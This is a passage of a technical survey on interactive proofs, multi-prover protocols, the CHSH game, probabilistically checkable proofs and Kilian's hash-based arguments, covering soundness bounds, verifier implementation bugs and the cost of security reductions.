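Restarting the verifier has the same effect. Suppose the verifier is a program that has already drawn its coins, and the prover can restore a saved copy of it. The prover plays once, notes the first challenge, restores the copy and plays again knowing that challenge. *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) studies protocols that remain sound under such restarts and are also zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Arguments of this kind exist for every problem in NP, provided there are hash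 functions for which finding two inputs with the same output is infeasible, but interactive proofs of this kind exist only for problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve.

A restart with fresh coins does much less harm. Each attempt gives the prover one more small chance, so the probability that at least one of a million attempts on the triangle protocol succeeds is at most 2.6 × 10^−11. The verifier takes part in every attempt and can stop after the first failure, whereas a prover can test forgeries of a non-interactive proof in private.

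Public-coin protocols are also easier to run safely. A sum-check verifier can toss each coin just before sending it, so a prover that read the verifier's memory between rounds would learn nothing useful. In the graph protocol, the same prover would learn the secret coin.

*Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) proves that public coins can always replace secret ones by turning the secret into a question about the size of a set. For example, take two graphs on six points and consider all pairs (H, α) in which H is a relabelled copy of either graph and α is a relabelling that leaves H unchanged. Each graph contributes 6! = 720 pairs, however symmetrical it is. If the graphs are isomorphic, they contribute the same 720 pairs; otherwise, there are 1,440 pairs in total.

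The verifier picks a random hash function with 2,880 possible values and a random target value, and shows both to the prover. The prover must produce a pair that hashes to the target, along with the relabelling that shows H is a copy of one of the graphs. If there are 720 pairs, the chance that any of them hashes to the target is at most 720/2,880 = 1/4. If there are 1,440, and the hash function sends any two pairs to independent values, the chance is at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. Repeating the test enough times lets the verifier distinguish the two cases with near certainty. Seeing the verifier's random choices usually doesn't help the prover when the claim is false, because usually no pair hashes to the target.

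The general theorem is stronger than this example. In the lecture notes *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory* by Sudan and Glasser (2007), it replaces a private-coin protocol that may err on both true and false claims with a public-coin protocol that errs only on false ones. The honest prover may have to work harder, because searching a huge set for an element with a given hash value can take far more effort than telling two graphs apart.

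### The verifier as a program

A small bug in the verifier's code can void the guarantee. If a sum-check verifier omitted the test g₁(0) + g₁(1) = C, a prover could claim any sum and still be accepted by following the rest of the protocol honestly.

Deployed systems contain many such errors. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024 in software for SNARKs, short non-interactive arguments widely used in blockchains. SNARKs have only computational soundness, but their software, like that for interactive proofs, has to translate claims into algebra and check the result. Of the 141 vulnerabilities, 124 undermined soundness.

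| Part of the system | Its job | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Expresses the claim as equations | 99 |
| Backend | Produces and checks proofs | 23 |
| Integration | Connects the proof system to an application | 13 |
| Frontend | Compiles the equations for the backend | 6 |

Security audits supplied 101 of the reports, so the counts partly reflect where auditors looked. Of the 23 backend vulnerabilities, 16 were in the verifier, which skipped necessary checks or did arithmetic incorrectly.

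Published soundness proofs contain mistakes too. In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) mention a proof system whose stated cheating probability was lower than the real one. To rule out such mistakes for sum-check, they proved its soundness in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step. Their bound is n·d/|F| for a polynomial with n variables and total degree d. For the polynomial whose sum is 12, this gives 9/|F|, slightly weaker than the 5/|F| calculated earlier.

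By late 2026 there were machine-checked proofs for larger protocols. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, lists several in Lean, including one for Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for circuits with addition and multiplication gates. Kim adds an Isabelle development for circuits that check database updates. AI systems wrote its code and proofs under Kim's direction. Isabelle checks the main error bound, but the step from that bound to the polynomial the verifier actually evaluates is proved only on paper. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) covers zk-STARK, a hash-based proof system, in an idealised model of the hash function.

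A theorem about a protocol doesn't cover the code that implements it. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated eight pieces of two production systems from Rust into Lean and proved properties of them, partly with AI provers. Lean's small kernel checks every proof, so an AI prover's mistake can't make a false theorem pass. The suggester and the core divide the work the same way in the suggester-verifier design. One AI prover proved two theorems about a scheduling function, but people still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants, the facts that remain true on every pass through a loop. The result also depends on the translation being faithful.

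Most of the software remains unverified. *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey with the same short title, examined zkVMs, which are systems that prove an ordinary program ran correctly. As of July 2026, nobody had formally verified a zkVM from end to end. The best result for a deployed verifier showed that its code matches a specification, but nobody had proved that specification sound.

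### A true statement that misses the point

Most of the 99 circuit vulnerabilities are in the claim rather than in the verifier. In 95 of them, the equations were too weak. For example, a programmer might write s · s = 9 to make s equal 3, but −3 also satisfies the equation. A prover that uses −3 passes every time, however large the field, even though the verifier checks the equation correctly.

Some statements look right but are far too easy to satisfy. Kim discusses Merkle trees, which condense a database into one short string called the root. A program hashes the records, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. To show that a record is in the database, a prover supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path from the record to the root, and the verifier recomputes the root from them.

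The statement "there is a path from this record to this root" can be true even if the record is not in the database. In a tree with 20 levels and 256-bit hashes, a path contains 5,120 bits that the prover can choose, and the root has only 256. If the hash function behaves like a random one, about 2^4,864 paths lead from any record to any given root, so the statement is true of practically every record, including ones that nobody ever stored.

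A prover with unlimited power could find a valid path for a record that isn't in the database, and so prove the statement without cheating. Requiring it to show the path wouldn't help, because it has one. Weaker provers can't find such a path, so with them the mistake may never become apparent. Kim therefore has to assume that nobody can find valid paths for two different records at the same place in the tree. Avoiding this assumption requires a claim about the database itself, which the verifier must then read.

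### What extra computing power can attack

No amount of computing power lets a prover predict a coin the verifier has yet to toss or change an answer it has already sent. The premises about coins and order therefore hold against every prover if the verifier draws physical randomness after each answer arrives and nobody else can restart or tamper with it. If the verifier generates its coins from a seed instead, extra computing power can help the prover predict them, which would break the premise about coins.

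A stronger prover can't put a bug into a correct verifier or weaken a well-stated claim, but it can find existing flaws more easily. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes a circuit in the cryptocurrency Zcash that had been missing an equation since May 2022. Expert cryptographers reviewed the circuit for years without noticing the flaw. On May 29, 2026, the security engineer Taylor Hornby found it with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model released the day before. Hornby's exploit created unlimited counterfeit coins in a test environment. Developers fixed the flaw within days, but because Zcash hides transaction details, cryptography alone can't establish whether anyone had exploited it earlier.

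Automated tools catch only some of these flaws. Kolozyan and colleagues ran six of them on real vulnerabilities in circuits. At least one tool found the flaw in 32 of 70 cases when the faulty code stood alone, but in only 11 of 56 when the tools had to search the whole project. A machine-checked proof of correctness would leave a stronger prover no flaw to exploit in the part it covers, and Wilcox and colleagues report that work on one for the Zcash circuit is beginning. Someone still has to judge whether the theorem is the right one. Kolozyan and colleagues warn that a proof checker also accepts a correct proof of a misstated theorem.

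## Isolated provers and written proofs read at random

Every protocol so far has a single prover, which remembers the whole conversation and can fit each answer to the earlier ones. A verifier that questions two provers separately can compare their answers, which lets it check far more problems than those in PSPACE. The soundness bound still holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but only if they can't communicate while the verifier questions them.

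### Two suspects in separate rooms

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, introduced the multi-prover model so that cryptographers could do without assuming that certain problems are hard. They compare the provers to two suspects who prepare a joint alibi before police question them in separate rooms. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand and share an unlimited supply of random bits. Once the questioning starts, they cannot send each other messages or overhear each other's conversations with the verifier. The provers work together, unlike the competing provers in debate protocols.

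*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example using a graph in which every point has the same number of lines. The provers claim that the points can be divided into two groups so that at least 90% of the lines run between the groups. The example assumes that if this claim is false, no division puts more than 60% of the lines between the groups.

1. The verifier picks a random line and sends each prover one of its two endpoints, chosen independently.
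2. Each prover answers 0 or 1, naming the group its point belongs to.
3. If the provers got the same point, the verifier accepts equal answers. If they got different points, it accepts different answers.

When the claim is true, provers that have agreed on a good division pass at least 95% of the time. They always pass when they get the same point, which happens half the time, and otherwise they pass at least 90% of the time. When the claim is false, they pass at most 90% of the time. Each prover sees only one point, so its answers define a division of the points. The provers must use nearly the same division to agree when they get the same point, and every division fails on at least 40% of the lines when the claim is false.

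A single prover that saw both questions would pass every time, because it would know whether to give equal or different answers. One secret bit sent from one prover to the other can have a similar effect, so the verifier has to block indirect channels too. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) point out in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that the timing of messages could carry information. They prevent this by fixing the order and time of every message in advance.

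The provers can agree on a plan in advance without weakening soundness, because the soundness bound covers every pair of strategies. Shared random bits don't help them either. For each value of those bits, each prover follows a fixed table of answers to every question. The provers' chance of success is an average over these pairs of tables, so some fixed pair does at least as well. With a hidden channel, a prover's answer can also depend on the other prover's question, which these tables don't allow.

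### Checking a certificate too long to read

In the graph example, the verifier only picks a line and compares two bits. It could do this even for an exponentially large graph if a short program computed the endpoints of any given line. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two isolated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every claim in NEXP, where certificates may be exponentially long. No claim outside NEXP can be proved this way, so MIP, the class of problems with multi-prover proofs, equals NEXP. NEXP is provably larger than P, so it contains problems that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can decide.

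The proof first turns the certificate into a list A of exponentially many true-or-false values. The list must satisfy exponentially many conditions, each involving three values, and a short program can compute which three. As with cut-and-choose, random spot checks would probably miss a single violated condition.

The provers therefore extend A to a polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable, as in the triangle-counting protocol. A sum of squares is then zero exactly when every condition holds. The verifier runs the sum-check protocol on this sum with the first prover. At the end, the verifier needs the value of the summed polynomial at one random point, and that value depends on three values of the extended A. The verifier has never seen A, so it must ask for them.

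A prover that can adapt would make up three values that fit, so the verifier needs answers from a function fixed in advance. To get them, it asks the first prover all its questions about A, then asks the second prover one of those questions, chosen at random. The second prover knows nothing else about the conversation, so its answers form a fixed table. If the first prover departs from the table on even one of 100 questions, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/100. A prover that departs from the table at least once in each of 1,500 repetitions goes unnoticed with probability at most about 3 × 10^−7.

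The provers could still agree on a table that doesn't come from a polynomial of the right kind, so the verifier runs a low-degree test. It chooses random lines parallel to the coordinate axes and asks for the table's values at several random points on each. In a proper table, the values along each of these lines are a linear function of position. If the values were x² instead, any linear function would match them in at most two places, and a third random point would almost always reveal the mismatch.

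A table with a few altered entries may pass this test, but the alterations do little harm because the sum-check protocol reads the table only at random points and rarely hits an altered entry. The hard part of the proof is showing that any table likely to pass is close to a single polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable.

Babai and colleagues attribute the increase from PSPACE to NEXP to the difference between a prover that can adapt its answers and a function fixed in advance. They also show that the provers may talk to each other between repetitions, because the bound for each repetition holds whatever happened before it.

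### The CHSH game

Distance can keep provers from communicating. Suppose trusted assistants question two provers 300 kilometres apart at the same moment and demand answers in less than a millisecond. Even light takes a millisecond to cover that distance, so no message can arrive in time. However, the provers may have shared pairs of entangled particles beforehand. Measurements on these particles can't carry a message, but their results can be correlated in ways that no plan agreed in advance can reproduce.

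The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, measures the difference. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes it with two provers, Alice and Bob. The verifier tosses two fair coins, s and t, each 0 or 1, and sends s to Alice and t to Bob. Alice answers with a bit a and Bob with a bit b. Their answers must differ if s = t = 1 and match in the other three cases.

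**With a shared plan.** Let a₀ and a₁ be Alice's planned answers to 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ Bob's. To win every time, they would need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. Every plan therefore fails for at least one pair of questions. If both provers always answer 0, they fail for only one pair, so the best chance of success is 3/4, however much computing power they have.

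**With entanglement.** Alice and Bob each hold one particle of an entangled pair. Each measures it at a chosen angle and gets 0 or 1. In the state they share, the two results agree with probability cos²(d), where d is the difference between the angles. Alice uses 0° for s = 0 and 45° for s = 1, while Bob uses 22.5° for t = 0 and −22.5° for t = 1. In the three cases that call for equal answers, the angles differ by 22.5°, and the results agree with probability

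cos²(22.5°) ≈ 0.854.

When both questions are 1, the angles differ by 67.5°, and the results disagree with the same probability. So Alice and Bob win about 85.4% of the time whatever the questions are. Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy does better.

Provers who can share **any no-signalling correlation** can win every time. Each has a box, and the pair of boxes takes in s and t and gives out a and b, choosing between the two winning pairs of answers with equal probability. Alice and Bob each see a fair coin toss whatever the other's question is, so neither learns anything about that question, which is why the boxes are called "no-signalling". Quantum theory rules such boxes out, but theorists use them to model provers whose only limit is that they cannot send each other messages.

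The game also shows why the verifier should repeat a test in sequence. Suppose the verifier plays two CHSH games at once, with questions s₁ and s₂ for Alice and t₁ and t₂ for Bob. If the provers play each game separately with a shared plan, they win both with probability 9/16. But if Alice answers 0 in the first game and s₁ · s₂ in the second, while Bob answers t₁ · t₂ in the first and 0 in the second, they win both games whenever s₁ = t₂ or t₁ and s₂ are both 0, which happens for 10 of the 16 possible sets of questions.

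### What a verifier can check when isolation is weaker

The table shows how the provers' shared resources affect the game and the claims that a polynomial-time verifier can check. EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP.

| What the provers share | Best chance in the CHSH game | Claims the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| A plan and random bits | 3/4 | NEXP |
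| Entangled particles too | about 0.854 | RE |
| Any no-signalling correlation | 1 | PSPACE with two provers and one round; EXP with polynomially many provers |
| Messages during the protocol | 1 | PSPACE, as with a single prover |

Entanglement can destroy the soundness of a protocol designed for provers without it. Cleve and colleagues show this with a 3 × 3 square of zeros and ones in which every row must contain an even number of ones and every column an odd number. No such square exists, because the total number of ones would be even when counted by rows and odd when counted by columns. The verifier asks one prover to fill in a random row or column and the other to fill in one of its cells. Without entanglement, the provers pass with probability at most 17/18. With two entangled pairs, they pass every time, so repeating the test cannot expose them.

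The rules of the square can be written as a logical formula with 24 clauses that no assignment satisfies. If a verifier asks Alice for values that satisfy a random clause and Bob for the value of one variable in it, entangled provers can convince the verifier that the formula is satisfiable. The same strategy defeats the cross-check in the proof that MIP = NEXP. Ito and Vidick (2012) proved that the low-degree test of Babai and colleagues remains sound against entangled provers, so a verifier can still check every claim in NEXP with a protocol designed to withstand entanglement.

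Entanglement also helps honest provers, so the verifier can set harder tasks. Ji and colleagues proved that MIP\*, the class of problems with multi-prover proofs when the provers share entanglement, equals RE. A problem is in RE if a computer can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time, with no limit on how long. One example is deciding whether a program halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

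For each program, Ji and colleagues construct a one-round game that entangled provers can win with certainty if the program halts, and with probability at most 1/2 if it never does. The main step compresses a game with questions too long for the verifier into one it can play. The provers measure their entangled particles to generate the long questions themselves, and the verifier uses short tests to check that they do so honestly. Each compression lets the verifier handle exponentially longer running times, and a self-referential construction extends this to all running times. The honest provers may need enormous amounts of entanglement, so the theorem doesn't offer a practical way to check programs.

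The result depends on the mathematical definition of isolation. Ji and colleagues give each prover its own quantum system. A looser definition lets the provers act on one common system if the order of their measurements makes no difference. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) shows that under this definition the verifier can check exactly the claims that a computer can refute in finite time whenever they are false, such as "this program never halts".

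Provers with arbitrary no-signalling correlations are easier to analyse. Ito's *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (2009) uses the fact that the no-signalling conditions are linear equations in the answer probabilities. Finding the provers' best strategy is therefore a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Ito shows that a computer can approximate the solution in polynomial memory, so two such provers in one round can't take the verifier beyond PSPACE, which an earlier protocol had already reached.

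More provers help because the verifier can make more comparisons. *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (2019) recounts that Kalai, Raz and Rothblum reached EXP with polynomially many provers. EXP is also the upper limit, because the linear program has exponential size.

No-signalling provers matter in practice because a single prover can be made to behave like several of them. Suppose the verifier sends one prover all the questions, each encrypted under its own key. The prover can combine the encrypted questions freely, but if its answer to one question revealed anything about another, it would have broken the encryption. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum use this idea in *How to Delegate Computations* to check a computation of t steps in a single round. The verifier runs in time nearly proportional to the length of the input, and the honest prover runs in time polynomial in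 t. The soundness is only computational, because a prover that can break the encryption can read all the questions and coordinate its answers.

### The PCP theorem

The fixed table of answers in the proof that MIP = NEXP is in effect a very long written proof, of which the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen places. A proof that a verifier can check this way is a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. The PCP theorem, which Arora and Safra and then Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy established in 1992, applies this idea to proofs of ordinary length. For every problem in NP, there is a polynomial-time verifier that tosses O(log n) coins for a claim of length n and reads a constant number of bits of a written proof, such that:

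- if the claim is true, some proof passes with certainty;
- if the claim is false, every text passes with probability at most 1/2.

The number of bits the verifier reads does not grow with the length of the claim or the proof. Only problems in NP have such proofs, because O(log n) coins have only polynomially many outcomes, and a computer that has the whole proof can try them all without randomness.

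Spot checks work because a PCP is written redundantly, using polynomials and low-degree tests. Any purported proof of a false claim therefore fails the check for at least half of the verifier's possible coin tosses.

Johan Håstad later showed that three bits are enough. The verifier randomly chooses which three bits to read and whether their sum should be odd or even, then checks that it is. For any fixed ε > 0, a true claim has a proof that passes with probability at least 1 − ε, while any purported proof of a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2 + ε. With this test, proofs of true claims can't always pass unless P = NP, because the possible checks would then form a solvable system of linear equations, and a computer could find a solution quickly.

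Repetition reduces the error, as it does for interactive proofs. With ε = 0.001, a verifier that runs Håstad's test 20 times reads at most 60 bits. A false claim passes every test with probability at most 0.501^20, just under one in a million, and a true claim passes with probability at least 98%. The verifier can choose all 60 positions at once. The error probabilities still multiply because the text is fixed, so the bits read in one test can't depend on the positions chosen for another, as the provers' answers can in the double CHSH game.

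### Why the text must come first

The PCP theorem bounds the chance that any particular text will pass, so it protects the verifier only if the text is fixed before the verifier chooses which positions to read. The bound does not apply to a prover that answers after seeing the positions. Suppose the verifier asks for the bits at positions 17, 402 and 9,051 and wants an odd sum. The prover answers 1, 0 and 0. The verifier then asks for the bits at positions 88, 402 and 6,000 and wants an even sum, so the prover answers 0, 0 and 0. The prover can pass every test for a false claim this way without having written any text.

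Keeping a record of past answers doesn't solve the problem, because the prover can keep one too. If a test includes at least one new position, the prover can choose the bit there to make the sum correct. When a long text is tested only a few times at random, each test will usually include a new position.

To fix the text, the verifier can have it delivered in full to a memory that the prover can't alter, and toss its coins only afterwards. The verifier still reads only a few bits, but someone has to transmit and store the whole text. Alternatively, the verifier can cross-check the answers with an isolated second prover or, under a computational assumption, have the prover commit to the text with a hash function.

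### A test on unsatisfiable formulas

Multi-prover protocols can also reduce the honest prover's work. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output of a SAT solver, a program that looks for assignments satisfying a logical formula. When none exists, the solver can produce a resolution refutation. Each step combines two clauses, such as "A or x" and "B or not x", into a new clause, "A or B". The last step produces an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The refutation may be exponentially longer than the formula, so a verifier may be unable to read it.

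The ResCertify protocol encodes the refutation as three polynomials. One represents the clauses, and the other two show which earlier clauses each new clause comes from. The verifier uses a low-degree test and a protocol related to sum-check to confirm that every step is valid. Its work is proportional to the length of the formula plus the logarithm of the length of the refutation. The honest provers' work is at most proportional to the length of the refutation times the number of variables, whereas the original sum-check prover essentially goes through every assignment.

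Czerner and colleagues tried a partial implementation on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. All but 16 runs finished within an hour. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional program that reads the whole refutation, and its advantage grew with formula size. The prover took about 150 times as long as picosat, the solver that had found the refutation. The formulas were small by the standards of solver competitions, and neither picosat nor tracecheck is state of the art.

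The implementation left out the low-degree test, so the verifier trusted that the answers came from polynomials of low degree. The measured speeds therefore cover only the remaining checks, which a dishonest prover could try to evade by adapting its answers. Czerner and colleagues argue that this trust can be reasonable when the solver's code is public and the concern is a wrong refutation rather than a malformed one.

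Even with the test added, the protocol would still assume that the provers are isolated. Czerner and colleagues point out that the verifier can't check that two provers are independent. They conclude that multi-prover protocols can provide "safety", for example against a solver's mistakes, but are unsuitable when "security" is needed.

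## Arguments that hold only if the prover cannot find a forgery

A verifier that can't keep provers isolated from each other can instead make a single prover commit to its answers before revealing the questions. The protocol then relies on a limit to what the prover can compute.

In an argument, answers that would convince the verifier of false claims exist, and the verifier is safe only as long as the prover can't find them. Soundness error is therefore a function ε(t), the largest probability that a prover running for at most t steps gets a false claim accepted, rather than the single number used for an interactive proof. For the argument to be useful, ε(t) has to be tiny for every t that a real prover could reach, but it may rise to 1 for larger t.

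### Commitments that open both ways

Early arguments accepted this weakness in exchange for secrecy. In *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (1988), Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau wanted a prover to show that it knows a satisfying assignment for a formula without revealing anything about the assignment, even to a verifier with unlimited computing power. The parties write the formula as a circuit of simple gates, each with a truth table, and play many rounds.

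1. The prover shuffles the rows of every truth table, flips the values in some columns, and sends a commitment to each entry.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and announces the result.
3. On heads, the prover opens every commitment and reveals which columns it flipped, and the verifier checks that the tables are correct. On tails, the prover opens one row in each table, and the verifier checks that these rows fit together and that the final output is "true".

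A prover that doesn't know a satisfying assignment can prepare for heads or tails, but not both. So it passes each round with probability at most 1/2, provided it can't change an entry after the coin toss.

One suitable commitment uses discrete logarithms. Both parties know a large prime p and a number g whose powers produce every non-zero remainder modulo p. The verifier picks a random non-zero remainder s. The prover picks a random exponent r, then sends g^r to commit to 0 or s · g^r to commit to 1. It opens the commitment by revealing the bit and r.

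Suppose p = 23, g = 5 and s = 8, and the prover sends 11. It can open this as 1 with r = 3, because 8 · 5³ = 1,000 leaves the remainder 11 when divided by 23. But 5⁹ leaves the same remainder, so the prover can also open it as 0 with r = 9. Every possible commitment can be opened as either bit, so the commitment reveals nothing about the bit. Brassard and colleagues point out that only the prover's knowledge fixes the bit.

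The two exponents differ by 9 − 3 = 6, which is the discrete logarithm of 8, the power to which 5 must be raised to give 8. Anyone who can open a commitment both ways can therefore compute the discrete logarithm of s with a single subtraction. This argument is a simple example of a reduction. When the prime has several thousand bits, no known method can compute such a logarithm on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

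To cheat, the prover also has to find the logarithm before the protocol ends, so computing power it gains later doesn't help. Brassard and Crépeau remark that an algorithm needing months on a supercomputer would not really matter for these arguments. This assumes that the verifier chooses fresh numbers each time. If it used the same numbers for a year, the prover would have a year to work on them.

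### What nobody knows about a hash function

Arguments with short messages usually rely on a hash function H, which turns a string of any length into one of n bits. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that the assumption behind them is difficult to state. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of length at most n and only 2^n possible outputs, so two of these strings must have the same hash. A program that prints this pair is short and fast. The statement "no efficient program finds a collision in H" is therefore false for every fixed hash function. People who make this assumption mean that nobody knows such a program.

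One way to repair the statement is to give the hash function a key. The function becomes a large family H_K, and a collision finder C has to cope with a member chosen at random:

advantage of C = Pr[C, given a random K, outputs X ≠ X′ with H_K(X) = H_K(X′)].

A program with one collision built in is now useless, because it would need a different collision for nearly every key. But in practice, people use fixed hash functions. Rogaway notes that the US standards institute NIST never indicated that it had picked SHA-1 at random from any family.

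The other repair keeps the same function and changes the theorem. "If an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then an efficient collision finder exists" is useless, because the collision finder exists whether or not the attack does. Rogaway replaces it with an explicit procedure that lets anyone with the means to attack the protocol produce a collision. They needn't understand those means, which could be a sealed device, a huge program or a talented brain. So if nobody can produce a collision, nobody can attack the protocol.

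The assumption that nobody can find collisions in the hash function has to hold for the prover too. The main evidence for it is that many skilled people have looked for collisions and failed. This is good evidence about a prover of similar skill, but much weaker evidence about one that is far better at cryptanalysis.

### Merkle trees

In 1992 Joe Kilian found a way for a prover to commit to the text of a PCP without sending all of it. The prover sends only a short commitment, the root of a Merkle tree built from the text.

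Suppose the text has eight symbols. The prover hashes each one to get h₁, …, h₈, and then hashes in pairs:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈;
- h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈);
- root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈).

To open position 3, the prover sends the symbol at that position along with h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈, the neighbours of the path from position 3 to the root. The verifier computes h₃, h₃₄, h₁₋₄ and the root, in that order, and compares the result with the root it already has. Doubling the length of the text adds only one hash to an opening.

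If the prover opens the same position to two different symbols, the two paths start from different inputs and end at the same root. Anyone who compares the paths level by level, going upwards, will therefore find a level where the inputs to the hash function differ but the outputs agree, which is a collision.

Conflicting openings almost certainly exist, for the same reason that a database's root has valid paths from records nobody stored. A prover with unlimited computing power could send 256 random bits as its root, wait for the questions, and then find openings for any answers that would pass the test.

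### Kilian's protocol

The prover and the verifier exchange four messages. The claim can be anything in NP, and an honest prover that has a certificate for it can write the PCP in polynomial time.

1. The verifier picks a random key for the hash function and sends it.
2. The prover writes a PCP for the claim, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses the coins for the PCP test and sends them.
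4. The prover works out which positions the coins select, and sends the symbols there with their openings.

The verifier checks every opening against the root, runs the PCP test on the symbols, and accepts if everything passes. *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited* (2021) gives the protocol in this form, with the verifier choosing the hash function. The timing of that choice matters because a prover that knew the hash key long in advance could use the time to look for a collision. The verifier keeps nothing secret, so anyone can check its verdict from a record of the four messages, as *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (2021) points out.

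If a PCP is 2^30 bits long, about 134 megabytes, and the verifier repeats Håstad's three-bit test 20 times, the prover opens at most 60 positions. Each opening includes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, so the prover sends about 58 kilobytes instead of the whole PCP. The verifier computes fewer than 2,000 hashes to check the openings.

### The soundness proof

A security proof for Kilian's protocol has to show that a prover with a good chance of cheating could also find a collision in the hash function. Kilian gave only an informal proof. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof that works for every PCP and has the tightest known bounds.

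Suppose the claim is false. The reduction runs the cheating prover until the prover has sent the root, then saves the prover's state. It restores that state N times, sends fresh coins each time, and records every symbol that the prover correctly opens. Each run reveals a few positions, and the reduction combines them into a text Π, filling any gaps arbitrarily.

Now let the prover face the verifier with new coins. If the verifier accepts, at least one of three things has happened.

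- **The text Π passes the test with these coins.** The reduction assembled Π without knowing the coins, so the PCP's soundness applies. The probability is at most the PCP error, ε_PCP.
- **The prover opened a position to a symbol that differs from the one in Π.** The reduction has a valid opening for its own symbol too, so it now holds a collision. The probability is at most ε_coll(t′), the chance that a program running for t′ steps finds one.
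- **The prover opened a position that the reduction never recorded.** If the prover correctly opens a certain position with probability δ in each run, the chance of missing it N times and then meeting it is δ(1 − δ)^N, which is less than 1/N. For a text of ℓ symbols, the total is at most ℓ/N.

Choosing N = ℓ/ε makes the last term equal to ε, and the result is

soundness error against t steps ≤ ε_PCP + ε_coll(t′) + ε, where t′ is about (ℓ/ε) · t.

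The second case does not rule out a prover that can find collisions. Such a prover can open the same position to different values for different coins, so its answers don't come from a single text and the PCP theorem doesn't apply. The reduction would find the contradiction between these openings, but the verifier can't run the reduction and sees only one set of answers, in which every hash is correct.

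The bound has about the right form. A prover can commit to the text with the best chance of passing and look for a collision only if the verifier's random choices would make that text fail. Chiesa and colleagues calculate that, under mild conditions, this strategy succeeds with probability ε_PCP + (1 − ε_PCP) · ε_coll.

In *Are PCPs Inherent in Efficient Arguments?*, Rothblum and Vadhan give evidence that efficient arguments like this construction inherently involve PCPs. They show how to convert an argument whose soundness reduces to the security of a cryptographic tool into a PCP, under certain conditions on the reduction. The efficiency of the PCP depends on that of the argument and the reduction.

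### What the reduction costs

The collision finder in this proof runs far longer than the prover, so the hash function has to withstand far more work than the prover itself could do. An earlier paper by the same group, *On the Security of Succinct Interactive Arguments from Vector Commitments* (2024), works through an example. The designer wants an error of at most 2^−40 against provers that run for 2^60 steps. The PCP has 2^30 symbols and an error of 2^−42, and ε is also 2^−42. The collision finder may then run for

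4 · 2^30 · 2^42 · 2^60 = 2^134 steps.

For an ideal hash function with λ output bits, the probability of finding a collision in t steps of work is at most about t²/2^λ, which here is 2^(268−λ). With λ = 309, this bound is 2^−41, and the three terms add up to exactly 2^−40.

For the 256-bit outputs of many common hash functions, the same formula gives an error of about 2^−23, or one in nine million, even with the best choice of ε. If designers model the hash function as a random oracle, the reduction can read the text from the prover's queries without rewinding, and about 160 bits are enough. Practitioners usually choose their parameters this way, so their guarantee depends on a stronger assumption than collision resistance.

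Chiesa and colleagues recover most of the loss by measuring the collision finder's average running time instead of its maximum. Closing the gap still looks hard, because they show that much better bounds would improve the analysis of Schnorr's identification protocol, a simpler scheme that cryptographers have studied since 1989.

Guarding against a faster prover requires only two more bits of hash for each doubling of t. But the estimate t²/2^λ no longer holds if the prover has a better method of finding collisions, and no choice of λ is safe until someone knows how good that method is.

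Running more PCP tests reduces ε_PCP but not ε_coll, because a prover that has found a useful collision can use it in every test under the same key. Repeating an interactive proof lowers its error exponentially without further conditions. In *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP*, Damgård and Pfitzmann found that the effect of repetition on error is considerably more complicated for arguments.

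Rewinding needs care if the prover is a quantum computer, because reading its answer can disturb the state that the reduction must restore. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* overcomes this difficulty and proves Kilian's protocol sound against quantum provers if its hash function has a stronger form of collision resistance.

### Why the assumption cannot simply be dropped

Two sets of theorems make it very unlikely that every problem in NP has a statistically sound protocol in which the prover sends as little as in Kilian's.

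Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad proved the earlier results in 1998. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) restates them for a problem that has an interactive proof in which, for claims of length n, the prover sends at most b bits in total and the parties exchange at most m messages.

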